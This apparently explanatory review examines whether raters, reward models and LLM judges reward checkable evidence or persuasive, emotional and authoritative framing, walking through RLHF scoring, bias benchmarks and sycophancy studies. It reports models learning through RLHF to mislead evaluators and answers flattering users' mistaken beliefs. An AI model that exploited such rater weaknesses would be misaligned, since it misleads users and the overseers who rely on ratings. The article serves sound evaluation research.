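# How human raters and reward models respond to checkable evidence and to persuasive or emotional framing

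## What is being compared, and how ratings become training signals

A chatbot's language model first learns to continue text, and later training teaches it to answer questions in ways that people approve of. This later training needs a measure of how good an answer is, which no program can compute for most questions. Instead, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It can then score answers that nobody has read. Researchers call this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Public sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also use this kind of vote to rank finished models.

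Raters may prefer an answer because they can see that it is right, or because it sounds confident, warm or learned. A verifiable explanation is a justification whose steps, quotations or sources the reader can check against something other than the answer itself. Persuasive framing is wording that makes an answer more convincing without making it more correct. The two often occur in the same paragraph, so it is hard to tell which one raises the score.

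### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics cure a cold. They do not: viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria. Here are four invented answers.

- *The leaflet answer (correct, with a reason the reader can check).* "No. Colds come from viruses and antibiotics act on bacteria. The leaflet in the packet lists the infections the drug treats, and the common cold is not on it."
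- *The ward answer (correct, with an emotional appeal).* "No. Picture a child on a hospital ward, dying of an infection that no drug can stop any more, because people like us took pills we didn't need."
- *The review answer (wrong, with a convincing reason).* "Yes, without question. A 2019 review in a leading medical journal followed 4,200 patients, and those on antibiotics recovered 2.3 days sooner."
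- *The bare answer (wrong and plain).* "Yes, they do."

The ward answer raises a real problem, drug resistance. That is a reason not to take antibiotics, but it isn't evidence that they fail against colds. The review answer looks like evidence because it gives a year, a sample and a result, but the review doesn't exist. It seems at least as well supported as the leaflet answer until someone looks up the source.

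A rater who picks the bare answer over a correct one probably doesn't know about viruses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a judgment error. They use "bias" only for a verdict that shifts systematically with something irrelevant to the task, as when a rater who would have rejected the bare answer accepts the same claim once it is attributed to a medical journal.

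### What "convincing" is made of

The review answer contains a confident phrase, a prestigious source and two precise numbers, so a preference for it does not by itself show which feature influenced raters. The table therefore adds one feature at a time to a plain answer.

| Feature | Example | What a reader could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | "Wonderful news: yes, they do!" | Nothing |
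| Emotional appeal | "Yes, and no loving parent would withhold them." | Nothing that bears on the claim |
| Assertiveness | "Yes, undoubtedly." | Nothing |
| Authority cue | "Yes, according to a leading professor of medicine." | The professor's own words, had the answer given a name |
| Amount of detail | "Yes, after 2.3 days on average." | Patient data, had the answer said where to find them |
| Checkable evidence | "No. The leaflet does not list colds." | The leaflet |

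Emotional tone is the mood of a statement, and a writer can express any claim in any tone. An emotional appeal is an argument with a feeling as its premise. Zhou and colleagues test twelve kinds of bias, including tone, which they call "sentiment", but not emotional appeal. Their example of sentiment compares a regretful statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with an excited statement that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. A result about sentiment is therefore weak evidence about how anyone would respond to the ward answer.

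Assertiveness distorts raters' judgments even when they are told to look only for mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators judged outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness skewed their judgments of errors, and they preferred the more assertive outputs overall. Detail can also mislead raters because it resembles evidence. In an example that Zhou and colleagues give under "concreteness", an answer writes the numbers out as 0.110 and 0.90, then makes the specific but false claim that the first is greater by 0.20. Detail also makes answers longer, which can itself raise ratings.

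Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, also belongs on the list, but it depends on the user's message as well as the answer. The answer "Antibiotics cure colds" is wrong in any case, and it may also be sycophantic if the user has written "I'm sure antibiotics cure colds."

### A citation that nobody opens

A citation serves as evidence if the reader opens it and as an authority cue otherwise. Most readers don't open citations. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing data of 900 American adults from March 2025. In that data, 88% of Google's AI summaries cited three or more sources, but people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with one.

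Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested experimentally how unopened citations affect trust. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every reply from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. For part of the cited group, the researchers replaced the links with ones drawn at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. Participants checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%, and even hovering the mouse over the citation number to see a web address counted as checking. When they checked a random link, average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference well within chance. Checking may have removed the increase in trust, but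 the people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with, since the experiment did not assign anyone to check.

Votes follow a similar pattern. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that in votes on literature reviews, answers with more citation markers also scored higher, even when they barely discussed the works cited.

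Expert raters seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers about the scientific literature, found a clear preference for citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. Holding length and content constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a more varied set of sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win. The comparison between the two platforms cannot show whether access to the sources explains the difference, because the voters' training, the questions and the statistical controls also differ.

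Few people check claims, probably mainly because it takes time. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had to research each sentence of a text online and label it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was. Few unpaid people voting on a chatbot will do that. Even paid readers struggle when time is short. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word-pieces) was correct. They also saw a model's argument for one of the answers. Before any RLHF, these evaluators erred in 41% to 43% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The answer key came from small groups of people with no time limit.

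Readers take in the confidence of "without question" just by reading the phrase, before they have begun to look for the missing review.

### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label for the better one, usually without a reason. If a rater prefers the review answer to a plain "No, they don't", the pair looks the same whether the rater chose in a hurry or spent an hour checking the medical literature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that labellers make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and that they may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

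To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. They then need a rule that connects two rewards with one choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

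If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not indicate that a response is true.

In an invented example, correctness adds 1.0 to the reward, convincing wording adds 1.5, and everything else adds nothing. The plain "No, they don't" scores 1.0, and the review answer, which is wrong but convincing, scores 1.5. The gap is −0.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) is about 0.38, so the plain correct answer beats the review answer only 38% of the time, even though correctness always adds to the reward. It beats the bare answer, which scores 0, 73% of the time. The ward answer is correct and, we assume, convincingly worded,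 so it scores 2.5 and also beats the review answer 73% of the time. A reward model with these weights would therefore appear to work well on any test where the correct answers are also the well-worded ones. The weights give the leaflet answer no credit for being checkable. Checkability could affect the score only if raters' choices had reflected it.

Training finds such weights by trial and correction. For each pair, the loss is −log P(chosen answer preferred), which is large when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability. Suppose the reward model starts out rewarding only correctness, giving 1.0 to the plain correct answer and 0 to the review answer, and the rater chose the review answer. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Training then shifts the rewards to reduce the loss. Once the review answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the plain answer's,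 the probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47, which counts as an improvement on this pair.

Miroyan and colleagues also estimated weights of this kind from real votes, by entering differences between answers into a Bradley-Terry model. They obtained 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations. All else equal, an answer with a one-unit advantage in length on their normalised scale would win about 58% of votes, and one with the same advantage in citations would win about 55%. These are correlations, and the longer answers may simply have been better.

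*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists assumptions behind the formula that it describes as often violated: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. The single-number assumption matters most here. A rater may find the ward answer more moving and the leaflet answer better supported, and see no need to trade one quality against the other, but the reward model must combine both into one score.

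Developers still use preference-trained reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. For mathematics and code, many developers now rely on rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer is right, but explanations for lay readers can seldom be checked this way.

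### Reward models and LLM judges

An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is an ordinary language model prompted with instructions, a question and usually two answers. It writes a short comparison and a verdict. A well-known prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes instructions to be impartial and to ignore the order and length of the answers. It also lists depth and "level of detail" among the merits to consider, so a judge following it literally might credit the review answer for its figure of 4,200 patients.

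A reward model normally takes no such instructions. It reads one answer at a time and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), outputs a score in a single pass, with no written reasoning. Its preferences come from its training pairs and the underlying language model, and changing those preferences requires retraining. Adding a sentence to an LLM judge's prompt can change its verdict, but so can things that should not matter, such as which answer comes first. Answer order cannot affect reward models that score answers separately, so Zhou and colleagues do not test them for it. The two categories overlap, since some developers train a language model specifically to write verdicts and call it a "generative reward model".

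Neither kind of model can open a source without tools for doing so. In the study by Hou and colleagues, four LLM judges were given the same answers as the researchers but had no access to the cited papers. The judges favoured varied citations by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers. A judge without access to a cited paper can treat the citation only as a sign of authority, unless it learned about the paper in training.

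### Rating, belief and decision

Studies in this area measure three outcomes, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others. The first, and the simplest to collect, is which answer people rate higher. Miroyan and colleagues measure this, and they treat a vote as a sign of what suited that user, not of what was correct. The second is what the reader comes to believe, which in the example is whether antibiotics cure colds. The trust scores of Ding and colleagues come close to measuring this, though trusting a reply is not quite the same as believing its content. The third is whether the reader then decides correctly. In the example, this means not asking the doctor for a prescription, and in the experiment of Wen and colleagues it means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

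A person's rating of an answer may not match what they believe or do afterwards. A nurse may rate the ward answer highest without changing her beliefs. A father may find the review answer pompous and vote against it, but still remember "2.3 days sooner" when his daughter starts to cough. Someone else may believe the leaflet answer and still ask for the pills, to be on the safe side. For this reason, Wen and colleagues distinguish human approval from correctness, and both from the reward used in training, which approximates approval. Optimising that reward can raise approval without raising correctness.

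Tone can still be a legitimate part of a good reply. Factual lookups made up only 19.3% of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues collected, and people also come to chatbots for advice or comfort. Suppose the father writes that his daughter has a cold, he has been up for hours and he feels useless. "No, antibiotics won't help, but you are not useless, and most colds pass on their own" is a better reply than the leaflet answer, and a rater who says so is not being misled. Zhou and colleagues define bias by features irrelevant to the task, so someone has to decide what the task was. That is easy for the bare question about antibiotics. For the father's message, raters could reasonably disagree about how much the kindness should count, although not about whether the antibiotics work.

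## Building answer pairs that separate evidence from tone

To find out whether raters and reward models favor confident phrasing or real sources, researchers construct answers to the same question that differ in a single feature. They then check whether the rater's choice or the reward model's score changes with that feature.

### Crossing correctness with framing

The researcher first needs questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a changed verdict is a mistake or a correction. The researcher then writes a correct and a wrong answer to each question, each in a plain and a persuasive version. Here are four answers to the question about antibiotics and colds, with the persuasive versions written assertively. The rewards use the invented weights from the previous section, 1.0 for correctness and 1.5 for convincing wording.

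| Version | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | "No. Colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't kill." | 1.0 |
| Correct, assertive | "No, without question. Colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't kill." | 2.5 |
| Wrong, plain | "Yes. Colds come from bacteria, which antibiotics do kill." | 0 |
| Wrong, assertive | "Yes, without question. Colds come from bacteria, which antibiotics do kill." | 1.5 |

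The assertive version scores 1.5 more than the plain one whether the answer is right or wrong, and the correct version scores 1.0 more than the wrong one in either wording. Comparing all four answers therefore recovers both weights, which no single pair can do. In real data, the effect of wording may depend on whether the answer is correct. For example, "without question" could add 2.0 to wrong answers but only 0.5 to correct ones.

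People and LLM judges usually choose between answers rather than score them, so the researcher counts how often they choose the correct one. For these rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct answer a 73% chance of being chosen when both answers are worded in the same tone, 92% when only the correct answer is assertive, and 38% when only the wrong answer is.

Crossing correctness with framing does not test the effect of checkable evidence, because a wrong answer can only cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support it, and the citation is then an authority cue. To compare checkable evidence with emotion, the researcher needs a second set of four answers, all correct: a bare answer, one with the packet leaflet, one with an emotional appeal, and one with both. The two benchmarks described below contain no such set. They test framing against correctness or general quality,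 so a good result on them does not show that a judge gives credit for evidence a reader can check.

### Holding length and content fixed

Longer answers can win votes for their length alone, so the plain version should include enough neutral words to match the length of the version with the cue. Adding "without question" makes an answer only two words longer, but most cues add more.

Content is harder to hold fixed, especially with an emotional appeal, because the appeal adds a claim. The ward answer mentions a dying child, but it also includes the claim that needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. A fair comparison therefore pairs it with a plain statement of the same claim: "No. Needless antibiotics help resistant bacteria to spread, and resistant infections can kill." If raters still prefer the ward answer, the emotion is a plausible reason. If the plain answer were only "No, they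 don't", the ward answer's extra information would explain the preference just as well.

Tone also has to suit the answer. "Wonderful news" fits "yes, they do" but sounds odd with "no, they don't", so a rater may react to the mismatch.

Writing thousands of such answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite existing ones and then check the rewrites.

### JudgeBiasBench

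Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. They drew 500 pairs for each kind of cue. Except when testing the effect of length, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. The rewriting model could still lengthen an answer while adding a cue, because this limit applies to the original pairs.

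For stylistic cues such as tone, assertiveness and authority, Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers. It weakened or removed the cue in the better answer and added it to the worse one, under instructions to keep everything else the same as far as possible. In a pair about antibiotics, for example, the correct answer would lose its confident phrases and the wrong one would gain some. A judge that goes by content should give the same verdict as before.

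A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if Gemini's choice matched the original human label. Of the 500 pairs for each cue, 397 remained for emotional tone, 380 for authority, 351 for assertiveness and 295 for sycophancy. A pair may have been discarded because the rewrite spoiled it, because the human label was doubtful, or because the cue skewed Gemini's choice.

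If the better answer cites a real source, weakening its authority cue may also remove its evidence. The judge then sees a source only in the poor answer, where the rewrite added one. The researcher would learn more from changing one answer at a time.

### CALM

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, designed CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases) to run without human raters. For its tests of tone, they took questions from two mathematics datasets and one school science dataset, gave GPT-4-Turbo the official answers, and told it to write a better and a worse answer to each question. The worse answer had to be as correct, complete and long as the better one, but less clear, coherent and satisfying. For a question about the price of a pen, the worse answer concludes that "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude", while the better one explains in three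 tidy sentences that the pen costs $1.

GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion the same. When Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reused CALM's data in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, they found these rewrites for only 150 questions, although Ye and colleagues' paper lists 500.

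The citations are added to answers to different questions, which come from public collections of preference pairs. The answers keep their wording, and GPT-4-Turbo appends an invented book reference, web address or quotation in brackets. For a book, it makes up an author, year, title and page number to suit the answer. Most citations in the released file seem to belong to other answers, so Lukassen and colleagues generated new ones.

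One of CALM's tests changes an answer's reasoning but keeps its conclusion. GPT-4-Turbo rewrites the better answer so that its steps make no sense, and the judge should now prefer the other answer. This comes closer to testing evidence than the tone test does, but the errors are easy to spot. In the pen example, the rewritten answer mentions the Sphinx, unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale, so a judge can reject it without checking any arithmetic. A harder version would say that the magazine costs $3 and the pen $2 less, which still makes $1. A reader would notice the error only by comparing the answer with the question, where the magazine costs $2 and the pen $1 less.

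### Counting changed verdicts

Zhou and colleagues measure the effect of a cue with the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

BSR = pairs judged correctly before the cue and wrongly after it / pairs judged correctly before the cue

Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which judged 80.1% of the 397 emotional-tone pairs correctly before the rewrite, or about 318. Its BSR was 4.7%, so about 15 of those verdicts became wrong after the rewrite. The BSR excludes the other 79 or so pairs, which the model had already misjudged. Wilson's method, which the paper uses for intervals on its overall rates, gives a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 7.6% for 15 changes in 318, so another model with a BSR of 6% would not be clearly worse.

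BSR counts only verdicts that change from correct to wrong. Across all nine kinds of cue that apply to this reward model, 288 verdicts changed that way, but 243 changed from wrong to correct. The net loss is 45 in 3,004 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, while the overall BSR is 11.4%. Many of these changes may come from the rewriting rather than the cue, since any rewording shifts a score a little and can change the verdict on a close pair in either direction. A neutral rewrite, by the same model that wrote the cued versions, would show how many.

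Ye and colleagues use two rates that need no answer key:

Robustness rate (RR) = verdicts that stay the same after the cue / all verdicts

Consistency rate (CR) = verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the original pair again / all verdicts

A judge that is wrong both before and after the cue counts as robust, and one that corrects itself counts as unstable. Zhou and colleagues object that such rates cannot tell a biased verdict from one that was wrong anyway. But the consistency rate captures something that BSR leaves out. An LLM judge may change its mind when it simply reads the same pair twice, and BSR would put some of those changes down to the cue. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the robustness rate from the consistency rate and call the result the excess:

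Excess (E) = CR − RR

The excess is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, minus the share that change on repetition. In CALM's results for invented citations, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o look fairly similar, with robustness rates of 0.846 and 0.787. On repetition, however, GPT-4-Turbo kept only 0.856 of its verdicts, while GPT-4o kept 0.925. The excess is therefore 0.010 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.138 for GPT-4o, so nearly all the changes in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts could be chance. This comparison is rough, because Ye and colleagues calculated consistency once for the whole set of questions and added citations to only some of them.

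The excess can slightly understate a bias, since a random change sometimes cancels one the cue caused. It can also differ from zero by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.05, or 5 changed verdicts in 100. For CALM's broken reasoning, where the verdict should change, they use RR + CR − 1 instead.

### Why each answer needs the cue in turn

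An irrelevant cue can make an answer more or less likely to be chosen. It causes mistakes only if it helps the worse answer or hurts the better one.

| | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rewards the cue | Correct verdicts become wrong | Correct verdicts stay correct |
| Judge penalises the cue | Correct verdicts stay correct | Correct verdicts become wrong |

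Suppose a judge marks down every angry answer. If researchers add anger only to the worse answers, the judge still rejects every one it rejected before, so its BSR is zero. Its measured accuracy may even rise, because it now also rejects some worse answers it used to prefer. The bias shows only when the better answer is angry. In CALM, GPT-4o kept 98.7% of its verdicts when the worse answer was made angry and 24.3% when the better one was.

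JudgeBiasBench puts emotional tone only on the worse answer, so a BSR of 4.7% shows that the reward model rarely rewards such tone. It doesn't show whether the model penalises a correct answer for sounding sad or cheerful, so calling the model "robust to emotional tone" would overstate the result. CALM applies its four tones to each answer in turn. For citations, the example that Ye and colleagues print has the invented source on the worse answer, and Lukassen and colleagues added a test with the source on the better one.

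Reward models allow a more direct test, because they score each answer separately. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose features that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. The researchers then add each feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that reward. Of the features that GPT-4o proposed for one reward model, 45.6% passed when added and 43.5% when removed, but only 35.6% passed both tests. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that the reward model responds to the feature, since the rewrite may have changed something else.

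The order of the two answers needs the same care when the judge sees both at once. CALM's released data always put the better answer first, so a judge that picked the first answer every time would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in half the pairs.

### What can go wrong with a rewrite

CALM's tests of tone are weaker evidence about correctness than they seem. Both answers in each pair are correct, so a judge that prefers a calm answer to an angry one has not accepted anything false. The better answer is better because it is clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can make it less so. If the clear explanation of the pen's price becomes an outburst, a judge may have good reason to prefer the relaxed answer. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only equally clear rewrites could show how much of the change in the judge's preference is due to tone.

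The angry answers also insult the reader. An answer about the price of two cars begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred the more formal of two correct answers about a dictionary. After the angry rewrite, it still called that answer "more direct and technically precise", but it switched to the other because the confrontational tone might put some users off. This verdict is easy to defend, since CALM instructs the judge to consider helpfulness. The test shows how a judge treats rudeness, but it gives little evidence of how a judge treats an emotional appeal such as the ward answer, which isn't angry at anyone. A better test of anger would use an answer that is angry about its subject, such as bacteria, instead of at the reader.

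Invented citations raise a similar problem. In one example that Lukassen and colleagues generated, the question describes how a bird grows up and asks for the last step. The answer says that the bird leaves its nest, and includes a citation attributing that sentence to Nelson Mandela in a 1994 interview. A judge that prefers the answer because of Mandela's name is following an authority cue, but a judge that trusts the answer less because of the citation may be right. Neither reaction shows how the judge would treat a real source. To test that, researchers need three versions of an answer: one with a real source that supports the claim, one with a real source that doesn't, and one with no source. The judge also needs a way to open the sources.

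The original labels can be wrong too. In one of CALM's pairs, the task is to translate a Turkish sentence that begins "Buradaki amacım", which means "my purpose here". The preferred answer translates this as "The purpose here" and the rejected one as "My purpose here", which is closer. The preferred answer also gives a much longer justification, which may be why it was preferred. Any measure that relies on the label, including BSR, counts a judge as wrong for picking the rejected answer.

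A model used as a filter can remove some of these bad pairs, but it has biases of its own. JudgeBiasBench drops pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict differs from the human label, so it loses any pair in which emotional tone misleads Gemini. The cue may then look weaker than it is, at least for judges that resemble Gemini. The filter also checks only which answer is better, so it can keep a pair in which the rewrite failed to add the cue, or made the better answer less clear, though still the better one. For the pairs they use to retrain reward models, He and colleagues check both that the rewrite added the intended feature and that the better answer is still better.

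Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter matters, using the pairs they built for training judges rather than the benchmark. GPT-4o had both written the new, worse answers and checked them, discarding 11.9% of the pairs. When the researchers repeated the check with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from another family, the two models agreed on 83.7% of pairs. They take this as a sign that using one model for both tasks has little practical impact. But two filters that each discarded 11.9% of pairs at random would agree on about 79%, so unless Qwen discarded a very different share, the agreement is not much better than chance.

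The obvious remedy is to have people rate the rewritten answers. The human labels in JudgeBiasBench cover only the originals. CALM's rewrites also come from a model, and Lukassen and colleagues found that some of them reverse almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. They conclude that only human judgments of the same items could show whether those items are hard to judge or the rewrites changed more than the tone.

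### A checklist for building pairs

- Use questions with a known answer, and recheck any labels that come from raters.
- Write correct and wrong answers in both wordings. To test evidence, also write correct answers with and without a source.
- Give the plain version the same claims as the emotional one, and about the same length.
- Put the cue on each answer in turn, and vary which answer comes first.
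- Include a neutral rewrite, and show LLM judges the original pair twice.
- Have people who don't know the purpose compare a sample of originals and rewrites for meaning, clarity and politeness.
- Report changes in both directions, with the number of pairs behind each rate.

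## Measuring which answers people rate higher

The closest published comparison of evidence with emotion is *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023). Breum, Egdal and colleagues prompted Llama 2, an open language model, to convince a sceptic that climate change is real, asking for a different kind of argument each time. A "knowledge" argument offers ideas or factual information, and a "support" argument offers emotional aid, companionship and warmth. Other arguments convey status (appreciation or admiration), trust, similarity, group identity, fun or conflict. A baseline prompt names no strategy.

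Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two of these arguments side by side and picked the more convincing one. Each combination of strategies had five pairs, and ten workers judged each pair. The researchers excluded 16 workers who failed quality checks, which left 2,016 judgments. They turned these into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model.

The raters found factual arguments ("knowledge") the most convincing, scoring them well above any other kind. Arguments based on status, trust and emotional support also scored well, while those based on identity and conflict scored poorly. A second copy of Llama 2, playing a moderately stubborn sceptic, changed its answer after more than half of the trust and support arguments, but knowledge ranked only fourth at changing its answer.

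The human result may overstate how far knowledge arguments lead. People saw only arguments that had already convinced the simulated sceptic, and since fewer knowledge arguments passed that test, those that did may have been unusually good. The published scores also leave out pairs on which fewer than 80% of workers agreed, which makes any lead look bigger, although the ranking barely changed with other cut-offs.

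The experiment also tested a narrower contrast than evidence against emotion. The support prompt told Llama 2 to be friendly and caring, which is closer to the kind reply to the tired father than to the frightening ward answer. The knowledge arguments contained factual claims, but by that definition the invented medical review in the antibiotics example would count as knowledge too. Workers saw the arguments as images, so they couldn't have clicked on a source. Every argument supported a true conclusion, so the experiment can't show whether factual-sounding text would also have won for a false one.

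### Reasons that deal with the alternative

In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) studied what makes one written reason more persuasive than another when there is no right answer. They had nine language models read two arguments on the same side of a controversial topic, choose the better one and explain the choice. They kept 30 pairs of arguments on which all nine models had agreed with the human label, so that competing explanations always defended the same choice. For 204 pairs of explanations, three Mechanical Turk workers said which was more persuasive, or that the two were equal, and wrote a sentence or two about why.

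Workers also marked whether each explanation had "contrast" (a statement of what was wrong with the rejected argument) and "novelty" (something the arguments didn't contain). In a model that predicted persuasiveness from contrast, novelty and length, contrast mattered most, followed by length. The more persuasive explanations were also more often novel, but among explanations of similar length, the difference in novelty was no longer significant, while the difference in contrast still was.

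A contrastive answer to whether antibiotics help with a cold might be "No. People often feel better after taking them, but a cold usually clears up by itself." This addresses a real reason for believing the opposite. A wrong answer can also be contrastive, such as "Yes. Doctors only deny it to save money." Raters who prefer contrastive answers may therefore be responding to better reasoning or to better rhetoric, and a task without a right answer can't show which.

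The models that most often chose the better argument did not reliably write the most persuasive explanations. GPT-4 judged persuasiveness, and the comparison covered only seven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Llama 2 ranked first for persuasiveness, ahead of GPT-4, but both models are now several generations old.

### Answers that agree with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people and reward models prefer a convincingly written answer that confirms a user's mistaken belief or one that corrects it. Both tended to prefer the truthful answer, but they picked the sycophantic one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Because the sycophantic answers were both agreeable and well written, this test doesn't show which quality led people to choose them.

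A second analysis in the same paper estimates the effect of agreement separately. It uses HH-RLHF, a collection of answer pairs from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. Each feature counts as +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The researchers then replaced the difference in rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of the features, and estimated the weights from the crowdworkers' choices.

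The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

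But agreement isn't always sycophancy. If a user writes "I don't think antibiotics cure colds", a good answer agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded each user's claim as well as the answers. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored how much each answer agreed with the user on a scale from 0 to 6.

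| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two answers differed in agreement, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. So at least some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues measured in HH-RLHF was probably for agreeing with people who were right.

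The Arena figure is more worrying but less certain than it looks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category with about that many, a 23-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. They suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators could explain why the datasets differ. Arena users vote on replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the request. It seems plausible that people are less willing to vote for a reply that corrects their own mistake.

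### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers evidence that raters may choose a confident wrong answer because its wording kept them from noticing the error, rather than because the error doesn't bother them. The researchers gave five language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive while answering how-to questions, describing products or summarising news. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

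| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, and crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, 21% for ordinary ones and 9% for assertive ones.

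The researchers checked only 300 answers for factual errors, across five kinds of instruction. If they split these evenly, the 24.6% represents about 15 of 60 answers, and its 95% interval would be about 15% to 37%, still far above 2.2%. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were shorter, so they may have had fewer errors because they made fewer claims.

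A separate group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third group rated assertiveness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertive wording may have raised the quality scores, or good answers may have struck people as more assertive. In an earlier round of the same study, with no instructions about tone, a refusal lowered an answer's score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

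### Tone and emoji in Arena's votes

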